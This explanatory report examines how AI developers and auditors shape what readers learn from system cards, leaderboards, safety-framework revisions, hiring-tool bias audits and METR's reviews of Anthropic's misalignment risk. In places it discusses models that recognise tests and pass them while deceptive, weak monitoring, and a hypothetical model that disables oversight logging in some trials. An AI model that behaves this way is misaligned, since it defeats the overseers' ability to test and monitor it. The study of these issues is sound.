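The Claude 4 system card of 2025 drew a more basic complaint about the choice of tests. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Claude Opus 4 was secretly hostile, but got very little of that confidence from the card. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic would have seen the same results if the model had been deceptive.

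Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive. The model then passes a test that an honest model would pass 99 per cent of the time and a deceptive one would pass 95 per cent of the time, because it can tell what the testers want. The reader should still think there is a 9.6 per cent chance that the model is deceptive. If a deceptive model would pass only 20 per cent of the time, the same result should reduce the chance to about 2 per cent. Readers can't tell which kind of test it was from a system card that gives only the pass rate.

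Nobody yet knows how to build a test that reliably catches a deceptive model, so much of this weakness counts as necessary complexity. Developers can compensate by using several methods. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It also discusses the limits of each, including the problem of models that recognise when they are being tested.

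The choice of which model version to report on matters in system cards too. The starkest warning about biological weapons in the Fable 5 card concerned Mythos 5 without safeguards. A card that covered only Fable 5 with its safeguards on would probably have been more reassuring, even if every result in it were correct.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

The best-documented dispute over reporting choices concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Developers have often advertised a top ranking.

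*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publishing only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its 2025 release of Llama 4, or 43 counting those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google tested 10 between January and March that year. As the paper acknowledges, several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

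Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are equally good, because every score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice without telling Arena. It scored 1,069 under one name and 1,052 under the other, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

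Arena replied that the difference between the two identical entries is ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. This is correct but doesn't answer the objection, because a company allowed to pick the higher score is picking the luckier one. If the margins, about 21 points either way, are the usual 95 per cent margins, the higher-scoring of two identical entries will score about 6 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of 27 about 21 points too high.

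Arena's estimate is smaller, at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it points out that this luck fades as new votes come in after the release. Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, of about 50 points for 20 versions in one passage and 100 points for 10 in another. Arena objects that those figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers had to assume. Arena's argument about the size of the inflation is stronger, at least for models that stay on the leaderboard long enough to collect many new votes, though the launch-day headlines appear before then.

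Withholding scores is harder to defend. Arena said it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, to stop companies from reporting their highest score in testing. This response disappointed Willison, because a company that can test dozens of versions and release the top scorer gets much the same benefit. Outsiders would also have learned from the hidden scores how good the company's models usually are.

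Arena argues that a company that finds its best version this way has found a better model, which is what a benchmark is for. That holds if Arena's voters like the same things as everyone else. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on Arena data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with limited benefit on other tasks. Arena notes that this test uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters. Like the nursing homes Lu studied, a developer can improve what the public sees without improving the rest.

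In April 2025, Llama 4 Maverick's score on the Arena leaderboard came from a version that Meta had customised to please human voters, which differed from the one it released to the public. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the public version to the leaderboard.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its April 2026 policy requires a company to confirm in writing that the model it tested before release is the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that scores from secret testing count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. But companies may still test several versions and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit each company to a few versions at once,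 such as three.

Even without secret testing, luck inflates top scores, because when many models take the same test, the winner is likely to be both good and lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates this effect for several leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. The top score on that test rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated inflation of the current leaders' scores. Halving the inflation would take about four times as many tasks. A company that announced one of those seven records may have hidden nothing and still given customers the impression of an advance that was mostly chance.

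### A model card that outsiders found useful

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for software that detects images of child sexual abuse, including images that nobody has identified before. OpenAI offers the software free to organisations it has vetted.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that, in OpenAI's evaluation, the classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, so an image it flags is about twice as likely to be abusive. Three early users also supplied figures. One confirmed 72 per cent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images, another banned a user in one of every four flagged cases, and a third found that the classifier caught 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations. Each figure is a share of a different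 total, so nobody can rank or average them.

None of the headline figures would have revealed the card's most troubling result. The classifier's main signal caught 61.3 per cent of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported, according to *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026). An average could easily have hidden this gap. If a tenth of the images had that tag and the classifier had caught 88 per cent of the rest, the overall rate would have been about 85 per cent.

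OpenAI also reported results by age and sex, and separately for photographs and AI-generated images. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) praises the card's disclosure that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children and that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video. A safety team can act on these facts, for example by sending more of the doubtful images to human reviewers.

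The card also explains why the classifier's *precision*, the share of flagged images that are abusive, can be very different on a real website from what it was in a test. Suppose a classifier catches 90 per cent of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in a thousand. In a test set that is half abusive, 99.9 per cent of its flags will be right. On a website where one image in 10,000 is abusive, it will catch an average of 0.9 abusive images and wrongly flag about ten harmless ones in every 10,000, so only 8 per cent of its flags will be right. A company could truthfully publish the 99.9 per cent figure without this explanation, and a small website that relied on it would hire far too few reviewers.

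Rodriguez and colleagues value the card for this kind of practical use. It describes what the software is for and how catching more abusive images also produces more false alarms, so an organisation can choose a threshold for flagging images. Some of the praise comes from an interested party, since co-author Camille François works at ROOST, which makes the free review tool that OpenAI connected to the classifier at launch. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues don't play down the racial gap, and they ask OpenAI to investigate its causes and show improvement.

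Outsiders can't easily check the results, because possessing the test images is a crime in most countries. According to ROOST, OpenAI uses the card to call for shared, independent tests. Because OpenAI gives the classifier away, it had less to lose from candour than it would with a commercial model. The card's readers also have to decide whether to install the software and how to use it, which fits Persson's argument that a discloser has reason to be clear when readers won't act without understanding.

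Other makers of such classifiers had not published model cards. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* attributes this to a very concentrated market, in which these companies, unlike developers of general-purpose models, don't have to document their products to win customers. Without comparable figures from them, nobody can tell whether 61.3 per cent is unusually bad or better than the rest, and OpenAI is the only company that critics can name for such a gap. That gives the others a reason to keep delaying publication.

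## Revising a safety framework without listing the changes

A company can report a result beside its limit and still mislead readers who don't know that it has changed the limit. Suppose the invented company revises its policy so that models must leave oversight intact in 85 per cent of trials, down from 90, and its next model disables the logging in 12 tasks out of 100, leaving it intact in 88. The company can again say truthfully that results stayed within its limits. The result would have breached the old policy, but only someone who compared the two versions would know.

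Comparing versions of a framework is slow because developers reorganise and reword the text when they revise it. A reader has to look for each old promise's counterpart in the new text and decide whether the two mean the same thing, and few people will do this for dozens of promises. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, the two sides argued about words that were still in OpenAI's framework. But if a company has deleted a promise, an auditor who works from the current text won't know to ask about it.

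The Midas Project logs the edits AI companies make to their policies, including unannounced ones, on its website, AI Policy Watchtower. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much of each revision the companies had disclosed.

### How Zhu counted the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, which gave Zhu twelve pairs of consecutive versions across which to trace 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, from as strongly as "must" to as weakly as "may".

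A change is *material* if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a given test result. Rewording and renumbering don't count. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" counts, because the developer had promised to cover everything on the list, but dropping one that follows "for example" does not.

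For each material change, Zhu asked what readers would learn from the developer's own account of the revision alone, such as a changelog or a blog post. Zhu classed a change as announced if they would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without giving the direction or substance. Otherwise it was silent. Microsoft, for instance, used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve months. Its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". Zhu classed this as partly announced, since readers can't tell whether the discussions became more or less frequent.

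The *silent revision rate* is the share of material changes that the developer's account doesn't identify. The strict standard treats partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient standard doesn't. Suppose a company makes ten material changes, of which it announces four, partly announces three and leaves three silent. Its rates are

strict: (3 + 3) ÷ 10 = 60%

lenient: 3 ÷ 10 = 30%.

### What the developers changed

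The real figures are close to the invented ones. Developers published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. Of these, 64 per cent were silent under the strict standard and 30 per cent under the lenient one.

Several revisions removed a number or commitment that outsiders could have used. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". The next version required only acceleration from "historical rates", and the company described its definitions as "sharpened" when it announced the update. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, but its 2025 version left outside evaluation to the company's discretion. This change is not among the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness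 Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks.

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. This excludes 173 new commitments, and if all of them counted as strengthenings, the share would fall to 48 per cent. Zhu also classed commitments as weakened if they became weaker in one respect and stronger in another. Without these mixed cases, the 75 per cent figure would be 70 per cent.

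Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development near danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns.

Under the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the figures were 33 and 30 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies therefore pointed readers to weakened commitments about as often as to strengthened ones, but were less likely to say which way a weakened commitment had moved.

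Google DeepMind accounts for much of the strict gap. It failed to fully announce any of its 23 weakenings, compared with 6 of its 17 strengthenings. Without it, Zhu's counts give 65 per cent for weakenings and 59 per cent for strengthenings. The gap is in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions, but four of those seven had four or fewer strengthenings each. The combined figures therefore overstate the evidence that developers in general are quieter about weakenings.

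### Redlines, lists and blog posts

Some developers describe their revisions in an itemised list of changes and others in a narrative, usually a blog post. Anthropic has also published *redlines*, copies of the policy with every insertion and deletion marked, for five of its eight revisions. xAI has published no account of its revisions. The table shows the revisions that Zhu traced in the main analysis.

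| Revision | Form of account | Items listed | Material changes | Silent, strict | Silent, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 11 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | List | 12 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 3 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 6 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
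| Meta 1.1 to 2 | List | 7 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | List | 6 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 3 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | None | – | 88 | – | – |

Zhu gives xAI no rate because the company published no account of its changes. If its 88 changes counted as silent, the overall rates would rise to 71 per cent under the strict standard and 43 per cent under the lenient one. A regulator that adopted the measure would have to count such changes as silent, or a company could avoid a bad score by publishing nothing.

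The type of account made little difference. Under the strict standard, 70 per cent of changes were silent in narratives and 61 per cent in lists, but with only eight revisions that gap could be due to chance. Accounts with more items tended to have a lower rate of silent changes, with a rank correlation of −0.58 (−1 would mean that more items always went with a lower rate). The correlation with length in words was only −0.24. Each item usually names a separate change, whereas a company can spend many paragraphs explaining one change. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 has more than 14,000 words, yet 58 of the 86 changes were silent under the strict standard.

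Still, with eight revisions a correlation has to reach about −0.74 to be significant by the usual test. The observed correlation also shrinks to −0.13 if the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Microsoft and OpenAI each published one item for every 3.5 changes, but Microsoft's strict rate was 86 per cent and OpenAI's was 57 per cent. The content of an item evidently matters too. Meta wrote that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", which gives the old rule, the new rule and the direction of the change in a few words.

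A redline shows every edit, so it leaves no change silent. Zhu checked this on Anthropic's small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. The written notes that Anthropic published alongside it left two of the five silent under the strict standard. But a redline gives trivial edits the same prominence as important ones, and it would help much less with a large revision. Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 "a comprehensive rewrite" on its policy page, which has no redline for that version. A redline of a rewrite would mostly show old paragraphs crossed out and new ones inserted, and readers would still have to match the old promises to the new ones themselves.

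Developers sometimes revise a framework without changing its version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file under the same label or at the same web address. In one, Meta deleted a few words from version 1.1 of its framework, so the framework no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most capable ones. Two people with different copies of "version 1.1" could have disagreed about which models it covered.

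### How reliable the figures are

A Claude model did the first round of coding. Zhu, who had designed the rules and held the hypothesis, then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually. After a spot check of 45 rows led to one correction, Zhu accepted the rest. Three fresh runs of the model produced some different codes, so Zhu re-examined 249 rows and had the model code them again without showing it the earlier answers.

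This process lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate from 53 to 30. The lenient rate therefore depends much more on how a coder reads phrases such as "refined processes". Two other Claude models later coded a sample of 50 rows. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent was below the level that researchers normally require even for tentative conclusions. However, their strict rates for the sample, 52 and 55 per cent, were close to Zhu's 58.

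No second person coded the changes independently. The models all came from Anthropic, whose revisions supply 42 per cent of the changes with an account. Their coding shows no sign of bias towards the company, since its combined strict rate of 62 per cent is close to the average, but coding by other people or another company's model would be a better test.

Some of the judgments are debatable. In 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing if its ability to build models outpaced its safety procedures. In the 2024 version, it instead said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu classed this as a silent weakening. But in its announcement, which *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes, the company said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. A defender of the change could argue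 that equally effective temporary measures keep the original promise.

The results also depend on how finely a coder divides the text. Suppose a company deletes three promises about audits and writes only that it has "updated its approach to audits". That is three partly announced changes if each promise counts separately, but one if the section counts as a whole. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent. This method is generous to developers, because a whole section counts as announced if any one change in it was announced. When a section counted as silent if most of its changes were silent, the strict rate was 58 per cent.

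### Why a change might go unlisted

Companies sometimes weaken a promise because circumstances have changed. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic told Transformer for *The end of voluntary pauses* that the company had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which hadn't happened. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the 2026 revision, adds that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes a less charitable prediction from 2024, when Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht argued that companies would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

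Either explanation could account for the weaker promise, but Anthropic announced that change. Its account of the revision did not mention that the company had also dropped a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards, or that it had moved its commitments on security audits into another document.

Specialisation within firms could explain such gaps. Zhu draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the shuttle *Challenger*, in which specialists each knew their own part and nobody saw how small departures from normal practice added up. At an AI company, the security team might revise one section and the lawyers another, while the person writing the changelog knows only the main themes. The changelog would then omit many changes, but there is no obvious reason why it would omit more changes that weaken the framework than changes that strengthen it.

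Zhu thinks the difference fits better with research on organisations that publicise their formal commitments but say less about loosening them. Zhu doesn't infer intent to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about what is new. A new safeguard is also easy to announce, while a weakening can be a detail that an editor trimmed. Google DeepMind, for example, once listed the sources it would use to monitor models after release, and later wrote only "post-market monitoring". Because so much of the difference comes from one company, specialisation remains a plausible explanation for most of the omissions at other companies.

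### A duty to list every change

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The invented company could write that it had "updated its oversight limits to reflect current research". Readers would get a reason but wouldn't learn that the limit fell from 90 to 85 per cent. The EU's Code of Practice requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but Zhu argues that a similarly general sentence would satisfy this requirement.

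Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework, in a form that readers can check against the text. This would cost little and wouldn't expose trade secrets, because the company has already published both versions. The list would also give the state specific claims to test. A company that described a weakening as a strengthening might breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

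Deciding which changes are material is difficult. In its notes on version 3.1, Anthropic described two clarifications that did not "significantly change the substance of the policy", plus some smaller edits. Zhu found four weakened commitments and one new one. One of the clarifications concerned a threshold for AI that doubles the rate of progress. Anthropic explained that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, though readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. Researchers might become twice as productive without progress becoming twice as fast, so the threshold may now be harder to reach, but a company could sincerely consider such a change immaterial and leave it off its list.

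A compulsory redline would remove that discretion. Zhu suggests that a redline alone would satisfy the proposed duty, but this conflicts with the requirement to state each change's direction. Anthropic didn't state the direction anywhere for two of the five changes in version 3.1. If the law required both a redline and a list of changes with their directions, readers could check the list against the redline. After a rewrite as large as version 3.0, the list would have 86 entries, so the company would also need to put the most important ones first.

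Readers can check a list of changes only if they can still get the old text, and California's rule on modifications doesn't mention previous versions. Anthropic's *Frontier Compliance Framework*, a separate document, has a changelog going back to December 2025, but Zhu found that the company had withdrawn the three earlier versions. Anthropic keeps a better record of its safety goals. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the original wording of a goal to match outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards, along with the target date and the date Anthropic reports meeting it. The EU's AI Office receives every framework update from the code's signatories within five business days, so it could compare versions without any new law.

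It is too early to judge the effect of California's duty to justify changes. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for the five after, but Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. One of the later revisions came from Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. Some developers may also be meeting the duty through documents Zhu didn't trace.

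In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the new laws. In it, OpenAI promises a changelog with "changes and justifications for material updates" within 30 days. But OpenAI (2026) says that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the older framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). If SB 53 applies only to the newer framework, OpenAI could change the thresholds in the older one without having to justify the changes, unless they also altered the newer one.

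## Audits whose published results hide their limits

An outside auditor with access to the invented company's records could find the seven runs in which the model disabled its logging, ask why the limit later moved from 90 to 85 per cent, and tell the public. But a company usually decides what its auditor examines. If this one hired a firm only to check that the figures in its 240-page report matched its test records, and they did, it could truthfully call the report independently audited. Many readers would then assume that somebody had checked whether the model was safe.

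Before an audit is published, someone must choose the auditor, the scope, the access, the statistic or standard, the passages to remove, and the form of publication. Any of these choices can narrow the result without making it false. New York City's law on hiring algorithms illustrates this because the city settled several of these choices in published rules.

### Local Law 144

Local Law 144 forbids employers in New York City to use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023. Employers must post a summary of the results on their websites, but the law doesn't make them stop using a tool that does badly in the audit. It relies on applicants, journalists and lawyers to react to the summary.

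The employer first decides whether its tool is covered. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives the score and an interview equal weight needs no audit, and it doesn't have to tell anyone how it concluded that its tool isn't covered.

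The employer, or the company that sells the tool, picks and pays the auditor. The rules exclude anyone who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who works for either company or has a financial interest in it. Even under these rules, the auditor still wants to be hired for next year's audit.

The law only requires the audit to cover sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of these, so a tool that rejected nearly everyone over 50 could get perfect results. The auditor works mainly from records of past applicants, many of whom may not have stated their sex or race. The summary has to give the number of people left out for this reason. If 6,000 of 10,000 applicants left the questions blank, the published figures describe only the other 4,000.

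The rules also fix the statistic, which is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.80. Federal guidelines on employment discrimination treat a ratio below 0.80 as a rough sign of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

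Many tools score applicants without selecting any. For these tools, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median, which can miss a disparity among the people who get interviews. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers, and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25, but the employer would still post 0.92.

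### How pooling hides a disparity

Averaging across several jobs can reverse the direction of a disparity. In a hypothetical example, an employer uses one tool for two jobs.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Group behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.50 | Women |
| Job B | 18 of 20 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 0.89 | Women |
| Both jobs | 68 of 120 (57%) | 85 of 120 (71%) | 0.80 | Men |

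The tool selects women at a lower rate than men for both jobs, and for job A women are half as likely as men to be selected. Yet women have the higher selection rate in the pooled figures, because most of them applied for job B, where the tool selects nearly everyone. This reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The pooled ratio of 0.80 also just meets the four-fifths guideline, so a woman applying for job A would see no sign of a problem in the pooled figures.

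The city's rules allow this. They require separate figures for each group the tool sorts people into, such as leadership styles, but not for each job. They also let an auditor combine data from several employers. An employer that uses the tool can rely on the combined audit if it contributed data, and one that has never used it can rely on other employers' data alone.

Combining data from several employers can hide more than combining data from several jobs. Suppose one firm's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, so the ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.40. The firm joins an audit with much larger employers, which together selected 4,950 of 9,900 men and 4,752 of 9,900 women. The combined ratio is 0.95, and the firm can post that figure as the result for the tool it uses.

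Auditors can have honest reasons to pool results. Only 20 women applied for job A, and selecting three more of them would have raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.80. A small employer may have too few applicants for any meaningful figure of its own. But the auditor could publish the counts for each job and employer alongside the pooled ratio, so that readers could see both the disparity and how few people it is based on.

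The rules handle small groups better. An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for a category with less than 2 per cent of the data, but the summary must include the reason, the number of applicants and their selection rate. Readers can therefore work out the missing ratio, whereas they can't recover separate results for jobs A and B once the auditor has added them together.

### Employers that post nothing

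Most employers seem to have posted no audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers' websites. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants about the tools. Wright and colleagues could not tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because an employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition. They called this uncertainty "null compliance".

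Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion over whether their tools are covered could also explain the high ratios. An employer that sees a poor ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, especially since posting the ratio might help someone sue for discrimination. If 30 of 100 audited employers did so, the public would see only the 70 reassuring audits.

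New York City did little to find out whether employers were complying with its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. His auditors called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, because it had no posted document to examine.

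The Comptroller also faulted the department's reviews of the bias audits. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of his 13 recommendations. Stricter enforcement should get more audits posted, but an audit that pools jobs A and B would still comply.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

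Auditors can use records to test for bias, but auditors of the most advanced AI models face harder questions, such as whether a model might work against its developer. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR assessed Anthropic's case that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low.

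METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A reader who learned only that METR agreed might expect the risk to stay low for the next model, although a more capable model would weaken METR's main reason for agreeing.

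Jurkovic and colleagues at METR read Anthropic's internal report, which contained examples that the company withheld from the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read all of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), including the monitoring appendix that starts on page 76, would therefore have thought better of the monitoring than METR did.

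Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing what a monitor misses can help someone evade it. Readers of a redacted report can know that material is missing but not whether it is good or bad news. METR told readers which it was in one sentence, without revealing the examples. A disclosure mandate could require every auditor to state whether the withheld material made the auditor more or less worried.

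### Agreeing with a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support

In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) had also agreed with a developer's conclusion but found the published evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

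METR added that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the original report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The summary "METR agrees that the risk is very low" would therefore have been true, but it would have left out METR's finding that Anthropic hadn't made its case.

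A safety assessor can agree with a company's conclusion for reasons the company never gave. An audit of a company's accounts would rarely leave this gap, because the auditor's opinion concerns the accounts themselves. A short summary can include both the assessor's agreement and its doubts about the company's method. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) did this in a ten-word heading on the October review, mentioning METR's doubts about the method before its agreement that risk is low.

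### Access, redaction and independence

METR publishes the terms of its work, so readers can compare what it could see and say in three assessments from autumn 2026.

| Assessment | What METR examined | Anthropic's power over the text | How Anthropic used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model's effect on AI research, informed by testing over 10 business days | Review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
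| Misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto the review or strike any part | No redactions; minor changes after its comments |
| Acceleration of AI research, November | Extensive non-public data | Strike non-public information | Struck most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR evaluated Opus 5.5 before release, but its September summary states that it did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies, and that it did not assess the model's alignment (METR, 2026). A customer who knew only that METR had evaluated the model could easily have assumed that it had done both.

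The October review had no redactions, but its contributors saw only one document and call their work "relatively lightweight". In November METR saw far more but could publish much less of what it saw. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This is a serious reason, and auditors with more access will often see more secrets that need to be removed. METR partly made up for the redactions by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

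The public still has to take much of the November conclusion on trust. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders can't judge whether METR or Anthropic is right about the threshold without some of the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

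Trust in an audit depends partly on the auditor's independence. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared such arrangements to the supervisors regulators place inside banks.

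Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants with comparable ties would probably have to step aside. None of this shows that METR softened a finding, and its criticisms in May and October suggest that it is willing to embarrass Anthropic. But METR worked on Opus 5.5 without pay, so it depends on Anthropic less for money than for permission to do future reviews.

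Even an independent auditor with full access might not be able to rule out hidden aims in a model. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a model's outputs can reveal properties such as bias but can't establish that hidden aims are absent. They define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access outsiders actually get, and they include California's SB 53 among the laws for which current tools can't close that gap.

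Methods that examine a model's internal workings might help. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which simple classifiers, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. Outside auditors could seldom use such methods under the 2024 and 2025 agreements on which the paper bases its ratings, though these came before the access Anthropic granted in October. Seth and Sankarapu accept that research on models' internal workings isn't yet mature enough to settle the matter, so a published audit should state which kind of evidence the auditor used.

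### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

More audits are coming. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary pledge on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies.

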